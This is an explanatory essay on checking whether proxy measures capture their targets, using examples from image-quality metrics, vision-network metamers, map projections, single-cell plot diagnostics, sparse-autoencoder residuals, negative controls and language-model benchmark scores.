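Matejka and Fitzmaurice chose the shapes themselves, but when two proxies are meant to measure the same thing, each can be used to generate tests of the other. In *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, Wang and Simoncelli (2008) hold one proxy fixed while maximizing and minimizing the other, then swap the two. People compare the resulting pairs.

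Their simplest example is the contrast between a bright square and a darker background. One model measures contrast by the difference in brightness, and the other divides this difference by the brightness of the background. Suppose brightness can range from 10 to 200, and we start with a square of 100 on a background of 50. The method produces two pairs:

| Held fixed | Background | Square | Difference | Difference ÷ background |
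|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 10 | 60 | 50 | 5 |
| Difference | 150 | 200 | 50 | 0.33 |
| Difference ÷ background | 10 | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| Difference ÷ background | 100 | 200 | 100 | 1 |

A square of 60 and a square of 200 on a background of 150 each differ from their backgrounds by 50. If nearly everyone sees more contrast in the first square, the difference is a poor measure of contrast. If people can't say which of the two pictures with a ratio of 1 has more contrast, the ratio has passed a hard test.

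Wang and Simoncelli then compared MSE with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how closely small patches match in brightness, contrast and pattern. On ordinary test pictures, it can be hard to tell which measure is better. Wang and Simoncelli (2005) reported how well each matched people's ratings of 779 distorted pictures. For 145 pictures with added noise, the correlation was 0.987 for MSE and 0.971 for SSIM. For 145 blurred pictures, SSIM was clearly better, with a correlation of 0.936 against 0.774 for MSE.

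For the competition, Wang and Simoncelli added noise to ten pictures at ten levels and altered the results with the gradient method described above. This gave 200 pairs, which five people each judged twice. When the noise was faint, people could only guess which picture in a pair was better. At medium and high noise levels, they chose much more consistently between pictures with equal MSE than between pictures with equal SSIM, so Wang and Simoncelli concluded that SSIM was the better measure.

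They had helped to develop SSIM, and one of the five participants was an author of the study. Participants also disagreed about the noisiest pairs with equal SSIM, so averaging their answers makes the pictures seem similar in quality even though individual viewers may have had a clear preference. The result is still strong evidence against MSE, because a picture that kept the original's detail could have the same MSE as one that had lost much of it.

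A proxy that survives the competition may still be wrong, and both proxies can fail. Wang and Simoncelli's sample pictures show faults in SSIM and MSE.

### Inputs that a network cannot tell apart

Some neuroscientists use image-recognition networks as models of human vision and rank them by how well their activations predict brain activity. This ranking is a proxy for how similar a network is to human vision. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested the similarity using pairs of pictures. To make each pair, they started with random noise and adjusted it until the network's activations at one layer almost matched those for a natural picture. Each layer in these networks depends only on the ones before it, so the later layers also responded similarly to both pictures.

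People sorted the adjusted pictures into 16 categories, such as kinds of animal or vehicle. They did well on pictures matched at early layers but little better than chance (6 percent) on pictures matched at the last layers, which the networks still recognised. Many of these last-layer pictures looked like noise. All ten standard vision networks in the main experiments showed the same decline, including three of the top four in the brain-prediction ranking at the time. Two networks trained to recognise spoken words had the same weakness.

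Adversarial training, which means training a network on pictures designed to fool it, made the adjusted pictures easier for people to recognise. But Feather and colleagues found that people still had trouble with the ones matched at late layers.

This is good evidence against the claim that these networks ignore the same differences people do. It is much weaker evidence against using the networks to sort holiday photographs, because a camera would never produce most of the adjusted pictures. The impostor datasets for t-SNE partly avoid this problem, because ordinary measurement noise can produce data like them.

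The test also finds only pictures that are the same to the network but different to people, and misses those that are the same to people but different to the network. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) starts from a natural picture and changes it, in directions taken from a network, until a viewer notices. Viewers were less sensitive to changes based on the network's early layers than to changes based on its late ones. Kamao and colleagues take this as a sign that the early layers match human vision less well, whereas Feather and colleagues had found the mismatch in late layers. Both results can be true because the experiments test for opposite kinds of mismatch. Kamao and colleagues used only one network, trained adversarially, to choose the directions.

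### Map where the distortion is worst

A constructed pair shows that a proxy can fail, but users also want to know how badly it fails in the part they are looking at. In the nineteenth century the French mathematician Nicolas Auguste Tissot worked this out for maps. He showed that a smooth projection turns a tiny circle on the globe into an ellipse. If a is the greatest stretch in any direction and b is the least, areas grow by a factor of ab, and the largest error in any angle, ω, is given by

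sin(ω/2) = (a − b)/(a + b)

On Mercator's map, a and b are always equal, so every circle stays a circle and only its size is wrong. On Lambert's cylindrical equal-area map, a is 2 and b is ½ at 60 degrees north. Areas are correct, but some angles there are wrong by 74 degrees. Cartographers often print a grid of these ellipses over a map so readers can see where it is distorted.

Tissot's ellipses show distortion only in the immediate area around a point. Fiji lies across the 180th meridian, where many world maps end, so neighbouring islands can appear on opposite edges even though the ellipses beside both look normal.

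There is no simple formula for the distortion in a plot of cells, so the program scDEED, described in *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* (Xia, Lee and Li, 2024), scores each dot separately. For a given cell, it lists the half of all cells that are nearest in the data and the half that are nearest in the plot, each ordered from nearest to farthest. It then measures the distance in the plot from the given cell to each cell on both lists, and calculates the correlation between the two lists of distances.

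Suppose each list had only three cells, and the nearest dots were 1, 2 and 5 units away. If the cells are in the same order in the data, the correlation is 1. If their order in the data is 1, 5, 2, the correlation is about −0.04.

To find out what scores would arise by chance, scDEED shuffles each gene's values among the cells, plots the shuffled data and scores those dots too. It flags a real dot as dubious if its score is at or below the 5th percentile of the shuffled scores, and calls it trustworthy if its score is at or above the 95th.

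Xia and colleagues tried this on a published t-SNE plot of 24,985 cells from the hydra, a small freshwater animal. The program flagged 4.77 percent of the dots, about 1,190, as dubious. One type of nerve cell appeared as two separate islands, and most of the dots in one of them were flagged. The cells in the two islands had almost indistinguishable gene activity, so the gap between them was probably an artefact. Raising the perplexity from 40 to 230 joined the islands and reduced the flagged dots to 0.51 percent. The similar gene activity is independent evidence that the second plot is better, but the drop in flags isn't, because Xia and colleagues chose 230 for having the fewest flags.

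scDEED rates a dot as trustworthy when its neighbours fit the data better than nearly all random ones would, so a trustworthy dot can still have a lot of error. The rating also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. When scDEED compared only the nearest 5 percent of cells, it rated almost every dot as trustworthy, because t-SNE's errors are mostly in the distances between clusters.

Errors in a t-SNE or UMAP plot can arise when the method calculates how strongly to link each pair of points, or later when it arranges the dots. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) checks the links before plotting. A point's precision is the share of its total link weight that goes to points with the same label, and its recall reflects how many of the points with that label it is linked to. For example, a cell with links of 0.5 and 0.3 to its own type and 0.2 to another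 has a precision of 0.8. When these measures are low, the expected clusters are already missing from the links, and rearranging the dots can't be relied on to restore them. When they are high and the plot still mixes the types, the error comes from the arrangement.

This check needs labels, which a biologist looking for unknown cell types doesn't have. Even when labels exist, they may not match real groups in the data. *Unveiling High-dimensional Backstage* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 papers on unreliable plots of this kind and found that many proposed new plotting techniques, while few dealt with evaluation or interpretation.

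### Check whether the remainder predicts the target

To test whether what a proxy discards matters to the user's question, one can subtract what the proxy accounts for and try to answer the question from the remainder.

Suppose a network's activation is (3, 1) for prompts with harmful intent and (3, 0) for all others, and a sparse autoencoder with a single feature reconstructs both as (3, 0). On harmful protmpts, the reconstruction captures 90 percent of the activation's squared length (9 out of 10), but it can't be used to detect harmful intent because it is the same for every prompt. The reconstruction error is (0, 1) for harmful prompts and (0, 0) for all others, so it can be used to detect harmful intent perfectly. Researchers can run the same check on a real autoencoder by training a linear probe on its reconstruction error. Prentice's criterion for surrogate endpoints has a similar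 logic, since it requires that the treatment predict nothing more about the outcome once the marker is known.

A check may find nothing because it tests for the wrong kind of pattern. In set II of Anscombe's quartet, subtracting the least-squares line from y leaves remainders of −1.90 at x = 4, 1.27 at x = 9 and −1.90 at x = 14. Across the whole set, the remainders have zero correlation with x, as they always do after a least-squares fit. An analyst who tested only for correlation would conclude that x could not help predict the remainders, although a parabola in x predicts them almost exactly.

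The opposite error is to test so many details that one of them predicts the target by chance. If 200 irrelevant details are tested at the usual significance threshold of 0.05, about ten will look significant, so any detail that passes needs a second test on new data.

### Test the edges and the empty cases

The competition between MSE and SSIM shows why tests should include the extremes of a proxy's range. Wang and Simoncelli varied the variance of the starting noise from 1 to 512. If they had tested only faint noise, they would have correctly found the two measures equally good for faint noise, but anyone who then used MSE on badly damaged pictures would have been relying on a test that didn't include them.

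Nobody can test every edge case. A chatbot might receive messages that are long, misspelled, angry or in another language, and ten such conditions, each present or absent, make 1,024 combinations. An evaluator has to choose the cases that will come up most often or in which a failure would do the most damage.

A negative control is a case where the target is known to be absent, so a sound method should find nothing. In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. They analysed the scan with a threshold of p < 0.001, which many researchers used at the time. Of 8,064 small volumes in the scan, 16 appeared to respond to the photographs. If the volumes were independent, about eight would appear to respond by chance, and the apparent activity disappeared when the researchers corrected for the number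 of tests. The result discredited the use of that threshold without a correction, rather than brain scanning in general.

A control is easy to pass if it differs from the real data in too many ways. scDEED shuffles each gene separately, which destroys the relationships between genes as well as the groups of cells. Cells that varied smoothly, with no distinct types, would therefore also look very different from shuffled ones. Random-weight controls for neural networks are stricter, because they keep the network's design and the text it reads and remove only what it learned. A method that never finds anything will pass any negative control, so researchers also need to test it on a case where they know the target is present.

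### Ask whether the loss would change a decision

An obvious difference between two proxies, or between two settings of one, may not matter. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LambdaLens*, varied one setting of a relative of t-SNE on six networks of linked items, such as research papers that cite one another. They kept the starting arrangement and random seed fixed, because different random starts alone had moved the layouts by roughly 17 to 27 percent of their size. As the setting rose, the dots kept moving on some networks but barely moved on others. The researchers also scored how well each layout kept items of the same class together. If two layouts look different but have the same score, someone who needs only the classes can use either. On Citeseer, a set of papers, even a nearly optimal setting kept the classes together less well than another plotting method did, so changing the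 method was worthwhile there.

People reuse proxies for decisions the original analyst never considered. For example, a layout good enough for finding classes may end up in a talk about how far apart the classes are.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose a company wants a language model to answer its customers' questions. It tests two models on 100 items, 20 for each of five skills, and both score 80 percent. Model A scores 80 percent on every skill. Model B scores 100 percent on four skills and 0 percent on the fifth, reading tables.

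The company can start by listing what the total leaves out. Each model missed 20 items, and 20 misses can be divided among five skills in 10,626 ways. A and B have the same total but differ in what the company wants to know. Breaking the results down by skill shows where the errors are, and all of B's are in one skill.

It can then check whether the breakdown predicts success in use. Say that half of all customers' questions involve tables, the other half is spread evenly over the other four skills, and models do as well in use as on the test. If a model's total is 80 percent and it gets a share g of the table items right, its average on the other four skills must be 1 − g/4. Its success in use is therefore

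½g + ½(1 − g/4) = 0.5 + 0.375g

Model A, with g at 0.8, succeeds 80 percent of the time, while model B, with g at 0, succeeds 50 percent of the time. A third model with the same total and perfect scores on tables would succeed 87.5 percent of the time. A model with a total of 80 percent could therefore succeed anywhere from 50 to 87.5 percent of the time, depending on its score on tables.

With only 20 items per test, the company should check how much of the pattern chance could explain. A score of 80 percent on 20 items has a standard error of 9 points, so A's equal scores don't show that its skills are equal. B's failure is much clearer, because even with a true success rate of 14 percent on tables, it would miss all 20 items only about one time in twenty. The company could also try larger tables than those in the test, and as a negative control it could remove the table from each question.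 A model that still gave the right answers would probably have seen them before.

Whether any of this matters depends on how often customers ask about tables:

| Share of questions about tables | Success of A | Success of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 90% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 80% | 50% |

B's success rate is 100 percent minus the share of questions about tables, so B is the better choice only when that share is below 20 percent, which is also the share of table items on the test. A company whose customers asked the five kinds of question equally often could rely on the total score, at least if all mistakes were equally serious. A company that could recognise questions about tables in advance might use both models. If half the questions were about tables, sending those to A and the rest to B would give 90 percent success.

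### Whether every check needs another check

A sceptic can object that all these checks replace one proxy with another, and that if each check needs its own check, nobody ever measures the target itself. The score on tables comes from 20 written items, which are a proxy for customers' questions. scDEED compares a plot with distances between cells, which are a proxy for biological similarity.

Sometimes people can measure the target directly, although this is slower than using a proxy and can still involve mistakes. The trials that exposed the failure of surrogate endpoints counted deaths, which were the outcome of interest. Similarly, a company can read a sample of real conversations to see whether customers got correct answers.

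When nobody can observe a target directly, as with reasoning, researchers can compare several independent methods of measuring it. In 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt called a result robust if such methods all lead to it. The methods can all be imperfect, provided that they fail in different ways. In 1913 the French physicist Jean Perrin listed 13 estimates of the number of molecules in a mole, based on phenomena as different as the jittering of tiny grains in water, the blue of the sky and radioactive decay. All fell between about 6 × 10²³ and 7.5 × 10²³. Every method relied on doubtful assumptions, but unrelated mistakes would be unlikely to produce such similar numbers.

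Agreement among methods can be much weaker evidence when their errors are not independent. Suppose each of three methods has a 10 percent chance of wrongly supporting a false claim. If their errors are independent, all three will support it only 0.1 percent of the time. If there is also a 5 percent chance of a shared flaw that misleads all three, that figure rises to about 5.1 percent, and adding a hundred more methods with the same flaw would not bring it below 5 percent.

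Wimsatt described a case of what he called pseudo-robustness. About a dozen mathematical models in biology had agreed that natural selection between groups of animals is a weak force. The biologist Michael Wade then found that the models shared simplifying assumptions that made it look weak, so their agreement mostly reflected those assumptions. Benchmarks that share a format can similarly agree because of the format, and the multitrait-multimethod matrix can reveal this.

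The hydra plot shows how hard it can be to apply Wimsatt's answer. EMBEDR, a rival program, flagged most of the dots as dubious, while scDEED flagged fewer than 5 percent. Xia and colleagues argue that EMBEDR can't be right, because the published plot would then be meaningless. That assumes the plot is sound, which is what the programs were supposed to test. Their better argument is that, within one cell type, the flagged and unflagged cells differed more in gene activity when scDEED did the flagging than when EMBEDR did. But both programs work from the same gene measurements, so an error in the measurements could distort both programs' results and the comparison between them. A more independent check would be to stain the living animal for a few genes and look under a microscope to see where the cells are.

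Feather and colleagues also showed each network's adjusted pictures to other networks. The pictures that other networks failed to recognise were mostly ones that people also failed to recognise, which suggests that much of the mismatch with people comes from quirks of individual networks. Testing with a second network can therefore reveal some failures before anyone recruits human viewers. But the networks learned similar tasks from similar pictures, so any flaw they all share would go unnoticed until a person looked.
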